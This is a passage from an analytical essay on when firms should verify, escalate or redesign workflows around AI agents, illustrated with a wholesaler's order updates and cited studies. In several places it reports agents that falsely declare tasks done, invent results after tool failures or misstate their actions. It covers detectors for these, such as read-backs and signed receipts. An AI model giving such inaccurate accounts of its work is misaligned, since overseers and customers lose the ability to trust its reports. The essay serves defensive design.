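Here *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t_fb* is how long it takes to learn whether the output was right, and *S* is the reviewer's accumulated experience. Computing power isn't one of the variables. More experienced reviewers can judge sooner, but their wages may rise faster than their speed. People gain that experience largely by doing the routine work that agents are taking over, so the supply of good reviewers may shrink just as firms need more of them.

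A firm verifies an output only if doing so costs no more than it is willing to spend. The dangerous cases are tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because the firm's best option may be to use the agent without checking its work.

When drafts get cheaper to produce, a lot of new work becomes worth doing only if nobody reviews it, and a firm that bears a fraction of the damage from errors will want to do it. The incentive to skip the check on any particular task stays the same, since skipping a $25 check saves $25 whether the agent's draft cost $50 or $1. But suppose a report is worth $20 to the firm. At $50 a draft, nobody commissions it. At $1, before counting errors, the firm loses $6 if someone checks the report and gains $19 if nobody does. If unchecked errors cost $50 per report on average, and $40 of that falls on customers or the public, the firm still comes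 out $9 ahead, while everyone together is $31 worse off.

I find this the most serious objection to relying on human review, because it applies even when reviewers are careful. But the argument is theoretical, and nobody has estimated its cost curves from data. The formula also overstates the cost of checking by including the whole wait until the truth comes out. A clerk can find the shop's missing return with one query, however long the customer waits for the refund. The cost of verification depends partly on whether someone has built tools that make it easy.

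### Reviewing less, with better tools

People can't read everything, so the best case for human review is that they can read what matters most. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that reviewers will move from checking everything to sampling and triage, and that firms will keep hiring experts where liability makes failure expensive.

The wholesaler example shows the value of checking only the large orders. Suppose the agent gets 2% of updates wrong, and an uncaught error costs $9,100 on the largest tenth of orders and $100 on the rest, for an average of $1,000. Without checks, errors cost $20 per update, while the agent saves only $5. If clerks check every update and catch 90% of the errors, the wholesaler at least breaks even when each check costs no more than $2.82. If they check only the large orders, at the same catch rate, they can spend up to $13.62 on each one. That pays for nearly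 five times as much time per order, which should help them catch more errors.

However, the wholesaler must know which orders are large. If the agent records an order for 1,000 units as 10, the update looks small and skips review, so the size should come from the customer's original order. Errors can also accumulate in the small orders nobody reviews, so the firm would need to spot-check some of them. For code, He and colleagues similarly recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go through without a human, and keep track of the code that humans no longer read.

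Better tools can make each hour of review more effective, for example by showing a reviewer the agent's actions and the records it changed instead of the agent's own summary. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal software training who ran a healthcare practice's platform that coding agents had built. She couldn't usefully review the code, so she approved the plan for each feature, tried the result in a private test version and decided what went live. The system's permissions kept the agents from accessing real patient data.

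This worked well for things she could see directly, but she ran into trouble with things she could see only through other software. Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report left missing checks out of its pass rate. She responded by deliberately recreating specific failures and confirming that the tests caught them. This is a single case with no comparison, but it shows that a reviewer's tools can also fail silently.

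Neither selection nor tools help for long if output keeps growing much faster than the time available to review it. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load offsets only 11.4. This is a serious problem for patent offices, courts and journals, which have to deal with whatever people send them. A company that runs its own agents, however, can limit their output to what its reviewers can handle. The software company had set its engineers a target for merged pull requests but none for review.

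## The case for handing uncertain work to a person

Reviewers run out of time when agents produce more than people can read, so advocates of escalation would let the agent pick the cases that people see. Suppose the shop's agent can't tell whether a customer returned an item before the deadline. If it guesses wrong, the refund looks like every other refund and probably nobody checks it. If it passes the case to a clerk, the shop pays for a few minutes of the clerk's time, but the clerk knows that the case needs attention. This is also less work for the clerk than reviewing finished work, because the clerk doesn't have to find the doubtful case among hundreds of good ones.

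Some cases also lack an answer that any model could find. If a new customer orders "the usual amount", even a very capable model can't work out the quantity, but someone can call the customer and ask. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that chatbots will never reach 100% accuracy, because some questions are unanswerable, but that they can still avoid confident falsehoods by declining to answer when uncertain.

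### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives a rule for when a pattern-recognition system, which sorts inputs such as images into categories, should decline to classify an input. The system rejects an input when the probability of classifying it correctly falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad a wrong classification is compared with a rejection. Engineers call this the *reject option*, and the rejected inputs typically go to a person.

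DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for agents built on language models. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right about a case, *c_l* the cost of handing the case to a person, and *c_w* the expected cost of an error. A correct action costs nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, and handing over costs *c_l* for certain. Acting is the better choice when

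$$(1-p)\,c_w \le c_l, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge 1 - \frac{c_l}{c_w}$$

Detectability enters through *c_w*, which is the expected cost of one error from the loss formula:

$$c_w = d\,c_r + (1-d)\,c_s$$

For the wholesaler's order updates, a caught error costs $10 and an uncaught one $1,000. Handing an update to a clerk costs $5, the same amount the agent saves by doing it. The hand-over thresholds therefore match the required accuracies calculated earlier, such as 95.4% when checks catch 90% of errors.

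When an agent can hand uncertain work to a person, the reliability threshold applies to each case instead of to the agent as a whole. An agent that is 90% sure of an update should go ahead when a mistake would be obvious and ask for help when it wouldn't be. The threshold can also be lower for small orders than for large ones, where an uncaught error costs more.

### A thousand order updates

Suppose the agent has 1,000 updates to process. It is right on 99% of the 600 easiest, 95% of the next 300 and 70% of the hardest 100, and it can tell which group each update belongs to. Working alone, it would make 51 errors: six in the easy group, 15 in the middle one and 30 in the hard one. The table gives the total cost of errors and hand-overs, assuming for now that clerks make no mistakes.

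| Detection rate (*d*) | Threshold for acting | Act on all 1,000 | Hand over the hardest 100 | Hand over 400 | Hand over all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | **$510** | $710 | $2,060 | $5,000 |
| 0.99 | 74.9% | $1,015 | **$918** | $2,119 | $5,000 |
| 0.9 | 95.4% | $5,559 | $2,789 | **$2,654** | $5,000 |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | $25,755 | $11,105 | $5,030 | **$5,000** |

For the same agent and the same updates, the best policy can go from handing over nothing to handing over everything, depending on how many errors are caught. If every error is caught, even the hardest updates are worth attempting, because a 30% chance of a $10 correction costs $3 on average, less than the $5 hand-over. If half the errors get through, the agent should hand over even the easy updates, because its 99% accuracy on them is slightly too low.

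The case for escalation is strongest in the row for 90% detection. The agent is right on 94.9% of all updates but needs 95.4%, so letting it act on everything would cost $559 more than leaving the work to the clerks. A firm that could only accept or reject the agent as a whole would have to reject it. If the doubtful 400 go to clerks, the same agent saves the firm $2,346.

Most of those hand-overs were unnecessary, because the agent would have been right on 355 of the 400 cases, or 89%. But with these costs, a hand-over is worthwhile even if it prevents an error as little as 4.6% of the time. A manager looking at the clerks' queue could easily miss this and conclude that the agent was far too cautious.

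### The risk-coverage curve

Handing over more cases lowers coverage, the share of cases the agent handles, and usually lowers selective risk, the error rate on those cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this the *risk-coverage trade-off*. To plot it for a real agent, someone ranks a sample of cases by certainty, hands over a growing number of the least certain, and records the error rate on the rest. In the example, selective risk falls from 5.1% at full coverage to 2.3% at 90% and 1% at 60%.

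The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. Here it is about 1.5%, against 5.1% for random hand-overs, which leave the error rate unchanged. The area is useful for comparing confidence scores but rather poor for choosing an agent, because it gives every level of coverage equal weight. For example, an agent's performance at 30% coverage is irrelevant to a firm that will never hand over more than a fifth of its cases.

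El-Yaniv and Wiener were particularly interested in the end of the curve where the system must never be wrong. They assume that a set of candidate rules includes one that classifies every case correctly. Their strategy keeps all the candidates that fit the training examples and answers only where those candidates agree, so its answers are certain to be right. If the set is finite, the share of cases the strategy must decline shrinks as examples accumulate. If the set is infinite, in some situations any system that must never err has to decline everything, even when the candidates are as simple as straight lines dividing two categories. Real agents don't fit these assumptions, but a firm that insists on no errors may likewise find that its agent hands back the whole job.

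### Doubts that are wrong or in the wrong place

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exactly right, and they never are. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that when the probabilities contain errors, there may be no single threshold that sorts cases correctly. They suggest a separate threshold for each category, set higher where the system is overconfident and lower where it is underconfident. When they sorted pixels in images of farmland into five categories, such as potatoes and bare soil, this gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every rejection rate they tried. But they chose the thresholds using the test data, and five adjustable thresholds will nearly always fit a given sample better than one. The suggestion still seems sensible for an agent that is consistently overconfident about one kind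 of order.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. In the wholesaler's case, with 90% detection, slight underconfidence costs far more than slight overconfidence. An agent that overstates its chances by five points keeps the middle group of updates, which costs the firm an extra $135. One that understates them by four points hands over all 1,000 updates, which costs an extra $2,346. Overconfidence becomes comparably expensive only at about 26 points, when the agent keeps the hardest cases as well.

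An agent's errors on the work it doubts may be the ones that checks would catch anyway. Suppose the checks still catch 90% of the 51 errors, but these include all 30 in the hardest group, perhaps because unusual orders produce unusual records. Every error that gets through is then among the other 21. Handing over the hardest 100 costs $500 and avoids only $300 in corrections. The firm should let the agent attempt them and hand over the middle 300 instead, for a total of about $3,303.

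The advice to "escalate when unsure" needs care, because an agent's confidence alone is not enough to decide when to hand over a case. The agent also has to compare the cost of a hand-over with the expected loss on the case, which depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how likely anyone is to notice. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the general rule in terms of expected loss, rejecting a case when that loss is too high.

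### Grading that rewards guessing

An agent can't escalate sensibly if its training has taught it to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students facing hard exam questions. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average. The student should therefore always guess, and so should a model trained and ranked by accuracy. A later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes this as one of two pressures toward hallucination, the other being the way models first learn by predicting the next word.

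Grading by accuracy gives the wholesaler's agent 94.9% if it acts on everything, 87.9% if it hands over the hardest 100, and 59.4% if it hands over 400. With 90% detection, ranking these options by cost gives exactly the opposite order, so grading by accuracy favors the most expensive one.

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a *confidence target* in the question itself, telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% sure, and to make the scoring match. The penalty needed follows from simple algebra. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *q* points and "I don't know" earns zero, then answering pays on average when

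$$p - (1-p)\,q > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{q}{1+q}$$

A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points sets the break-even point at a target *t*. A 75% target needs a penalty of three points, and a 90% target needs nine. United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* likens the approach to older versions of the SAT, the American college entrance test, which also penalised wrong answers. But the SAT deducted only a quarter of a point, so it discouraged just those answers with less than a one-in-five chance of being right.

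The wholesaler's target of 95.4% corresponds to a penalty of 20.8 points per error. Under that scoring, acting on all 1,000 updates earns −112 points, handing all of them to a person earns zero, handing over 100 earns 442 and handing over 400 earns 469. The scores now rank the four options in the same order as the costs do. A buyer could in principle test candidate agents this way, setting the penalty according to how easily its own staff would notice a mistake.

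Scoring of this kind may not give developers much control over how often a model answers. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a training method called TruthRL, which rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. By the same algebra, that amounts to a target of 50%. When they retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. They got more control by training the model only to answer well and using a separate confidence score to decide when it should abstain. A firm could then adjust the score's threshold as its costs or staffing change, without retraining the model.

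### Comparing systems at equal coverage

Agents that hand over more cases make fewer errors, even if they choose those cases badly. Handing over 100 of the wholesaler's updates at random would cut the expected errors from 51 to about 46 without improving the agent's judgement.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers as a share of all questions (0.05% against 8%), but the second gives more right ones (72% against about 5%). Neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. The fair test is to adjust one model's threshold for answering until both answer the same share of questions, and then compare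 their error rates.

Some of the improvement reported when models decline uncertain questions can come from answering fewer questions. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven models list the information a question required, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating was high enough. On 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6%. Declining the same number of questions at random would have reduced wrong answers to about 11.5%. So roughly 1.6 points of the 4.2-point improvement came from answering less, and the other 2.6 from choosing which questions to answer or answering them better.

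Şenol also classifies 69% of the abstentions as "lost value", presumably because the model got those questions right when it had to answer. If so, about 31% of the declined questions would have produced errors, more than twice the average rate. Handing over questions with that error rate is worthwhile whenever an error is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a hand-over.

Zhang and colleagues split the gains from abstention into better answers and better choices about which answers to withhold. TruthRL beat simple confidence thresholds at equal coverage on three open models and three sets of factual questions. With a stronger confidence score, however, the two approaches were equally good at choosing which answers to withhold, and about 84% of the answers each withheld would have been wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly. These results may not carry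 over to agents that take long sequences of actions, but the same method of comparison applies to them.

Two systems can keep the same share of cases but differ in which ones they keep. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to attempt a mathematics problem or delegate it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems, nearly the same share as it could solve (81.8%), yet only 79% of its decisions were correct. It would have made slightly fewer wrong decisions by attempting every problem.

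### When the queue fills up

The worked example assumes that clerks can take 400 of every 1,000 cases. Fumera and colleagues observed in 2000 that handling a high rejection rate usually takes too long to be practical, and they tested only rates up to 20%, the range they thought mattered most for applications.

A firm with limited staff can start from the number of cases its people can handle instead of from the cost of a hand-over. Franc and colleagues prove that the best policy has the same form whether the firm sets a price on hand-overs, a maximum error rate or a minimum coverage. The firm should hand over the cases with an expected loss above some cut-off and choose at random among those exactly at the cut-off. If the wholesaler's clerks can take 250 cases, they should get the hardest 100 and a random half of the middle 300, at a total cost of about $2,722.

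Planning by capacity also has the practical advantage that filling 250 places only requires a score that ranks the cases in the right order, whereas a price-based threshold requires accurate probabilities. An agent whose confidence is consistently ten points too high would still send the same 250 cases to a person.

The arrangement gets worse when volume grows and staffing doesn't. At 3,000 updates there are 300 hard ones, but the clerks can take only 250, so the agent has to attempt the other 50. The cost per thousand updates rises to about $3,251. An extra place in the queue is worth 45 cents if the next case is from the middle group and $27.70 if it is a hard one, and the firm can use these values to judge when to hire.

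Delay builds up before the people handling requests reach full capacity. By the simplest queueing formula, a clerk who can handle ten requests an hour and receives eight at random times finishes each one an average of half an hour after it arrives. At nine and a half requests an hour, the average is two hours. If customers mind waiting, each hand-over does more harm as the queue gets longer, so under the rule the agent acts on more doubtful cases. Silent errors would then be most numerous on the busiest days. A manager can at least see a backlog growing and slow the agent down, which is harder to do with errors that nobody has found.

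### Handing over half-finished work

The $5 cost of a hand-over assumes that the clerk gets the information normally needed. If the agent passes on an order number with the note "unable to complete", the clerk has to find the customer's email, work out what the agent has already changed and possibly undo it. Suppose each hand-over then takes $15 of the clerk's time. With 90% detection, the threshold for acting falls from 95.4% to 86.2%, and the best policy is to hand over only the hardest 100 updates, at a total cost of $3,789. Handing over a hard case is worthwhile up to a cost of $32.70, but the limit for the middle group is $5.45. A little extra work for the clerk can therefore rule out three-quarters of the hand-overs, so it is probably worth having the agent attach the original order, its proposed change and the reason for its doubt.

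An agent that works in steps also has to decide when to give up. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to estimate, throughout a model's reasoning, the chance that its final answer would be right. The model stopped as soon as the estimate fell below a fixed value, in effect applying Chow's rule repeatedly. On olympiad mathematics problems, a model that normally got 43% right finished only a tenth of the problems but got 91% of those right, compared with 75% for the best alternative method. It therefore produced only about nine correct answers per hundred problems, instead of 43.

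Stopping early saves computing time and leaves the person less to fix, but some runs that look hopeless would have recovered. In Davidov and colleagues' proofs, stopping as soon as the estimate drops is guaranteed to beat waiting until a fixed point only if a bad run can't recover in the meantime. Unlike agents solving mathematics problems, agents that change records may also leave changes that need reversing. If the agent has already altered an order when it gives up, the hand-over has to include reversing that change, so the easiest time to ask is usually just before the first action that is difficult to undo.

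### When the person does no better

Şenol compares an abstaining model to a physician who refers a patient to a specialist. The comparison works partly because a referral helps only if the specialist knows more. Escalation looked so good for the 1,000 updates because the clerks never made mistakes.

Suppose instead that clerks make the three uncaught $1,000 errors per thousand updates assumed earlier. Each hand-over then costs $8, and with 90% detection the threshold falls to 92.7%. The agent should now keep the middle group, because its 95% reliability there is above the threshold. The best policy costs $3,089.

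The clerks will probably do worse than their average on the cases the agent finds hard. If checks catch a clerk's errors as well as they catch the agent's, handing over a case is worth $5 only when the clerk's error rate on that kind of case is at least 4.6 percentage points below the agent's. On the hardest updates, a clerk who is right 80% of the time is well worth the $5 if the agent is right 70% of the time. If the clerk just approves whatever the agent proposes, the firm pays $5 a case for the same errors.

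The agent and the clerk may also be stuck for the same reason. When the new customer orders "the usual amount", the clerk can't work out the quantity any better than the agent can. The customer is the person to ask, and an agent that can write to the customer directly doesn't need a clerk to do it.

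## The case for designing workflows that expose errors

Escalation helps only with cases that the agent doubts. An agent that tells a customer it has changed an order when it hasn't may have no doubts. Advocates of workflow redesign accept that agents make such mistakes and change the steps around the agent so that the mistakes show up. In the loss formula, this raises the detection rate *d* but does not change the error rate.

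For the wholesaler, whose uncaught errors cost a hundred times as much as caught ones, raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the required accuracy from 99.0% to 95.4%. An agent that errs on 2% of updates makes twice as many errors as the wholesaler can tolerate in the old workflow, but fewer than half as many as it can tolerate in the new one. Even if the new checks cost $1 per update, the required accuracy is only 96.3%. To raise *d* that far, the wholesaler has to catch four in five of the errors that used to get through. That may be a lot of work, but it is ordinary programming, whereas nobody at the wholesaler can halve a language model's error rate.

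### Measuring the work before calling it done

The best evidence that a workflow can expose errors comes from mechanical design. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had agents write code that builds three-dimensional models of parts such as flanges and brackets. Four language models attempted each of 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts per workflow. Software then measured every part and compared it with the specification. An attempt counted as a silent failure if the agent produced a valid part and declared it done, but the part failed at least one check.

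Agents that wrote the code in one go declared 153 of the 156 attempts done, and 22 of the attempts were silent failures. In another workflow, the agent received measurements of each version, without target values or a verdict, and could revise its code. The system accepted "done" only after the agent had seen measurements of the final version. Silent failures fell to five, and the share of "done" claims that were true rose from 64% to 96%. These agents still failed on 35 attempts, but 30 of those failures were visible because the part didn't build or the agent didn't claim to have finished. The detection rate was about 86%, compared with 61% for the agents that worked in one go.

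Much of the improvement seems to come from the rule about when an agent may say "done". Rodrigues and colleagues reran the second workflow with the same measurements but let agents submit new code and declare it done in the same message. There were 14 silent failures, compared with five under the original rule, and only 68% of the claims were true. The difference in silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056), and one of the four models had more of them under the original rule. Two of the reruns also took place three months after the originals. The difference in the share of true claims is far too large to be chance.

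Three of the five failures that remained under the strict rule were brackets with a specification that can be read in two ways, and measuring the part cannot show which meaning the customer intended. In another, the agent noted in its final reply that a hole was half the required length but still declared the part done. Code that compared the length with the specification would have caught the error.

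### The end-to-end principle

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) described the reasoning behind this rule in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return wrong data, the software may make a mistake while copying, the network may lose or change part of the file, and either computer may crash halfway. They propose checking the finished copy rather than making every step more reliable. The receiving computer reads the copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number that changes if the data changes) and sends it to the sender. The program declares the transfer complete only if this matches the checksum of the original.

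A perfect network would not remove the need for that last check, because the disk or the copying software could still damage the file. On one network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each link between gateway computers verified a checksum, so programmers assumed that their files were safe. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while moving data through its own memory, where no checksum applied. Over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files by hand with old printed listings.

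Saltzer and colleagues apply the same argument to delivery receipts. A network can confirm that a message reached the other computer, but the sender wants to know whether the program there acted on it, and only that program can confirm that. Similarly, when a tool returns "request received", an agent knows only that the request arrived. The order system may accept a request and reject the change a minute later, so only the order record can show that the update happened.

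The endpoint depends on what the person wants. The order record shows that the system saved the change, but the customer cares about what arrives. A wholesaler can't wait for the delivery before confirming each change, so a reasonable compromise is to check the last record that staff can easily correct, such as the warehouse's packing list.

Checks along the way mainly save effort. If each step of a 20-step task goes wrong 2% of the time and the only check comes at the end, an agent that starts again after each failure needs 1.5 runs on average. For a 100-step task, it needs about 7.5. Earlier checks would avoid most of that repetition, but the final check still determines whether the job is done.

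The file-transfer program can compare its result with the original, and an order update can be checked against the customer's request. Many agents, such as one that writes a market forecast, have nothing comparable to check against. The case for redesign is therefore much stronger for work that changes records or reports known figures than for work that depends on judgement.

### Checking that the action happened

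*Reading the record back* is the most direct use of the principle. After the agent saves a change, ordinary code queries the database and compares each field with the value the agent meant to save. This exposes changes that the agent reported as successful but the system never saved, or saved only in part. It misses errors in the intended values, such as a wrong quantity that the system saved correctly. The comparison has to cover the record's contents because, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out, complex work requires checking that a record is complete and correct, not just that it exists.

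In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested agents on tasks where the tool's report of the outcome was sometimes wrong. Letting agents check the resulting state cut incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points, and by 51.9 points on a small set of tasks that were only partly complete. Across models, the reduction ranged from 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported outcomes cautiously. Wang introduced the faults deliberately, so the results show how much checking helps when a fault occurs, not how often faults occur.

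Reading back also helps when a reply gets lost. If the order system saves a change but the connection drops before it replies, the agent sees only a timeout. Trying again might duplicate the order, and giving up might leave it unchanged. Wang argues that reasoning alone can't guarantee the right choice, because the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the change was saved. The agent can check the record before retrying, or the system can give each request an identifier and ignore repeats. Interfaces with these kinds of protections cut duplicate actions by 56.9 points.

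*Completion reports built from receipts* rely on records of the agent's tool calls instead of the agent's own account of them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools writes a signed receipt for every call, including the tool's name, the number of results and key facts such as prices. The language model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. Other software then compares the agent's statements with the receipts. On 1,200 invented responses containing a false claim, it detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of 600 clean responses. Basu inserted the false claims, and real ones may be subtler.

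The hard part of that comparison is working out what the agent's prose claims. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which flags a run if the logs show no tool output but the answer asserts an action or result that could only have come from a tool. A shop can avoid the problem by generating the customer's message from the receipt instead of the agent's prose. But if a tool returns wrong data, the receipt will contain the same error. And a receipt for a request shows only that the system received the request, so the message should use the receipt from the read-back.

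*A required "could not complete" status* lets the agent report failure accurately. Every task must end as complete, partly complete or not completed with a reason, and the system allows "complete" only when the checks pass. The status exposes failures the agent has detected but would otherwise play down. The checks are needed because the agent can't report failures it hasn't detected.

Agents need credit for using the status, just as they do for abstaining. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) observes that common tests of tool use give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score whenever both leave the question unanswered. Wang scores a safe refusal or an early stop as correct when the task's rules call for it, which is closer to what a firm wants.

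### Checking that the content is right

Rules that must always hold can expose a wrong figure even if nobody knows the right one. The lines of an invoice must add up to its total, and sales by region must add up to national sales. The agent that misnamed a filter and got sales for all regions would fail this test because its "northern" figure would equal the national one. But the test misses errors that leave the sum unchanged, such as swapping the northern and southern figures.

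*Independent recomputation* catches the swap. A separate program fetches the data again, calculates the figure and compares the two results. It has to fetch the data itself, because a program that starts from the agent's download will repeat the agent's mistake. Even then, the results will match but both be wrong if the source is wrong or if both calculations use the wrong definition of a sale. Recomputation also takes longer than looking up a receipt. Basu puts the delay from fetching sources again and repeating calculations at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

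*Matching quotations to documents* works for claims taken from text. The agent must give the exact words that support each claim, and code searches for them in the named document. The search immediately catches an invented quotation, but it misses a real one that doesn't support the claim, comes from an out-of-date contract, or starts just after the word "not". Someone still has to read the passage to judge whether it supports the claim. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore reports whether the record of the evidence is intact separately from whether the evidence supports the claim.

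### Letting someone else see the change

An agent can draft its changes, and the system can show the difference between the old and new records before saving anything. A clerk who sees "quantity 40 → 60, delivery address unchanged" can judge the edit in seconds. The comparison exposes edits that nobody asked for, such as a change to the wrong customer's order. It is much weaker at exposing omissions, because a change the agent failed to make doesn't appear on the screen.

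The display must be generated from the actual change, not from the agent's description of it. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) found mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did when handling sensitive data. To see whether an agent had emailed a password, for example, they checked the contents it passed to the email tool. The order may also change between the draft and the save, so the system should refuse to save if the record no longer matches the one on the screen. In Wang's tests, protections against out-of-date records and withdrawn permissions prevented unsafe changes in half the runs tested.

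Some people will approve a long list of changes without reading it. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern. The paper's own coding agent uses software outside the language model to decide which edits need a person's approval. In a test of 11 operations with a simulated cautious developer, it stopped for all four that needed approval and for two that didn't. Claude Code, another coding agent, was given the same preferences as written instructions and stopped for only two of the four. The test was tiny, and another language model decided which operations needed approval, but the result suggests that written instructions are less reliable than rules enforced by software.

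*A second party who can see the record* brings in knowledge the firm doesn't have. The wholesaler's customer knows what they ordered, so a confirmation that lists the recorded items, quantities and prices, not just "Your order has been updated", gives them a chance to spot a mistake. In the customer-service tests Advani studied where only the agent could operate the system, false success made up nearly half of the failures. The method misses errors in anything the second party doesn't know or doesn't read, such as a charge to the wrong internal account.

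### Keeping error messages out of the model's context

A model given error messages among its source material may turn them into a plausible report, as Wu's system did when it invented an industry crisis. A program had written the error messages to the same output as its results, and the most important repair was a small change that sent them to a separate channel. In another incident, a system alert ended up in the chat history, and when the user asked an unrelated question, the agent told them to change their computer's security settings.

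Separating the channels stops the model from inventing an explanation around the error, but somebody still needs to know that the step failed. If the results are missing, the workflow should stop and report "could not complete". It should also distinguish an empty result from a failed search. Wu spent weeks on a backup problem partly because the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools, and the empty results made it look as though nothing was wrong. Separation doesn't help with a wrong value that looks like normal data, such as sales figures for the wrong region.

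### The order agent's workflow, before and after

In the wholesaler's original workflow, the agent reads a customer's email, sends the change to the order system, receives a reply and writes to the customer. A clerk skims the agent's messages at the end of the day.

A café asks to raise its order from 40 cases to 60. The warehouse has already locked the order for packing, so the order system replies "request received" and then drops the change. The agent tells the café that its order is now 60 cases, and the clerk sees a polite, normal message. The café finds out when 40 cases arrive.

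A restaurant orders 24 cases of 12 bottles at $3.60 a bottle, and its purchase order lists a total of $1,036.80. The agent enters 24 in a field that counts bottles, so the system records 24 bottles for $86.40. The agent confirms "your order for 24", and the restaurant receives two cases.

In the redesigned workflow, the agent can only draft a change. Code checks the draft against fixed rules, including that the sender is the customer on the order and the total matches the purchase order. If the draft breaks a rule, a clerk sees the old record, the proposed one and the customer's email side by side. If it passes, the system saves the change, code reads the record back, and the customer receives a message generated from that record.

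The café's change passes the rules because the café asked for 60 cases, but the read-back shows 40. The task ends as "could not complete", the café gets no false confirmation, and a clerk calls the warehouse that afternoon. The rules stop the restaurant's order earlier because the entered total of $86.40 doesn't match the purchase order's $1,036.80, and a clerk corrects the unit. If the purchase order had given no total, the rule that compares totals would have had nothing to check, and the read-back would have passed because 24 was the number the agent meant to enter. The restaurant's only protection would have been a confirmation reading "24 bottles (2 cases), $86.40".

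The table uses invented numbers to show how such checks could raise *d* from 0.5 to 0.9 for an agent that errs on 2% of updates.

| Kind of error | Errors per 1,000 updates | Caught before | Caught after | Main new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change not saved, or only partly saved | 6 | 3 | 6 | Read-back |
| Wrong figure entered | 7 | 3 | 6 | Total matches the purchase order |
| Wrong order changed | 4 | 3 | 4 | Sender matches the customer |
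| Request misunderstood | 3 | 1 | 2 | Confirmation built from the record |
| **Total** | **20** | **10** | **18** | |

The expected loss from errors falls from $10.10 per update to $2.18, so the wholesaler goes from losing $5.10 on each update to gaining $2.82, before paying for the checks. The agent is no more accurate than before, and if most of its errors were misunderstood requests, the same checks would reduce the loss by much less.

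### Rules for code and rules for judgement

Code can check whether a total matches, but not whether a customer would accept a substitute product. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) separates rules by whether a fixed procedure can settle them from stated facts without interpretation. Code can tell whether a firm has kept its logs for 24 months, but someone has to judge whether a disclosure is adequate. Many rules contain both kinds of condition. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, code can compare the dates, but a person or a model has to decide whether a conflict is material.

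Using code to check a condition that requires judgement is a much worse mistake than using a model to check one that code could settle. The code may approve every disclosure that merely mentions a conflict, and nobody learns that the question of judgement went unanswered. In the opposite case, the firm pays for an unnecessary model call.

A firm might ask a language model to sort its rules into those code can settle and those that need judgement, but Rhodes found that models do this badly. Of 231 conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance, GPT-4o classed 41 as ones code could settle, while Llama 3.1 classed 145 that way. On the rules of a credit agent already in use, all four models sent too many judgement questions to code, from 29% to 71% of them. Those shares rest on only 24 conditions, and the models are old, but a newer reasoning model did worse, at 92%. The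 wholesaler can avoid the problem because it writes its own rules, and one person can sort a few dozen by hand, but a bank's agent may have to apply thousands of conditions that a regulator wrote.

Even a suitable rule fails if the check reads the wrong field. The credit agent, for example, may not mark a customer's consent as logged unless the customer has explicitly consented. But the agent fills in that field itself, so checking it would only confirm the agent's own account. Rhodes therefore allows only checks that read information the agent can't write. For the order agent, that means the customer's original email and the database, not the agent's notes. A check may also test only part of a rule. Rhodes describes a generated check that covered one of its rule's three clauses, and a pass from such a check can easily look like a pass for all three.

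### False alarms and delay

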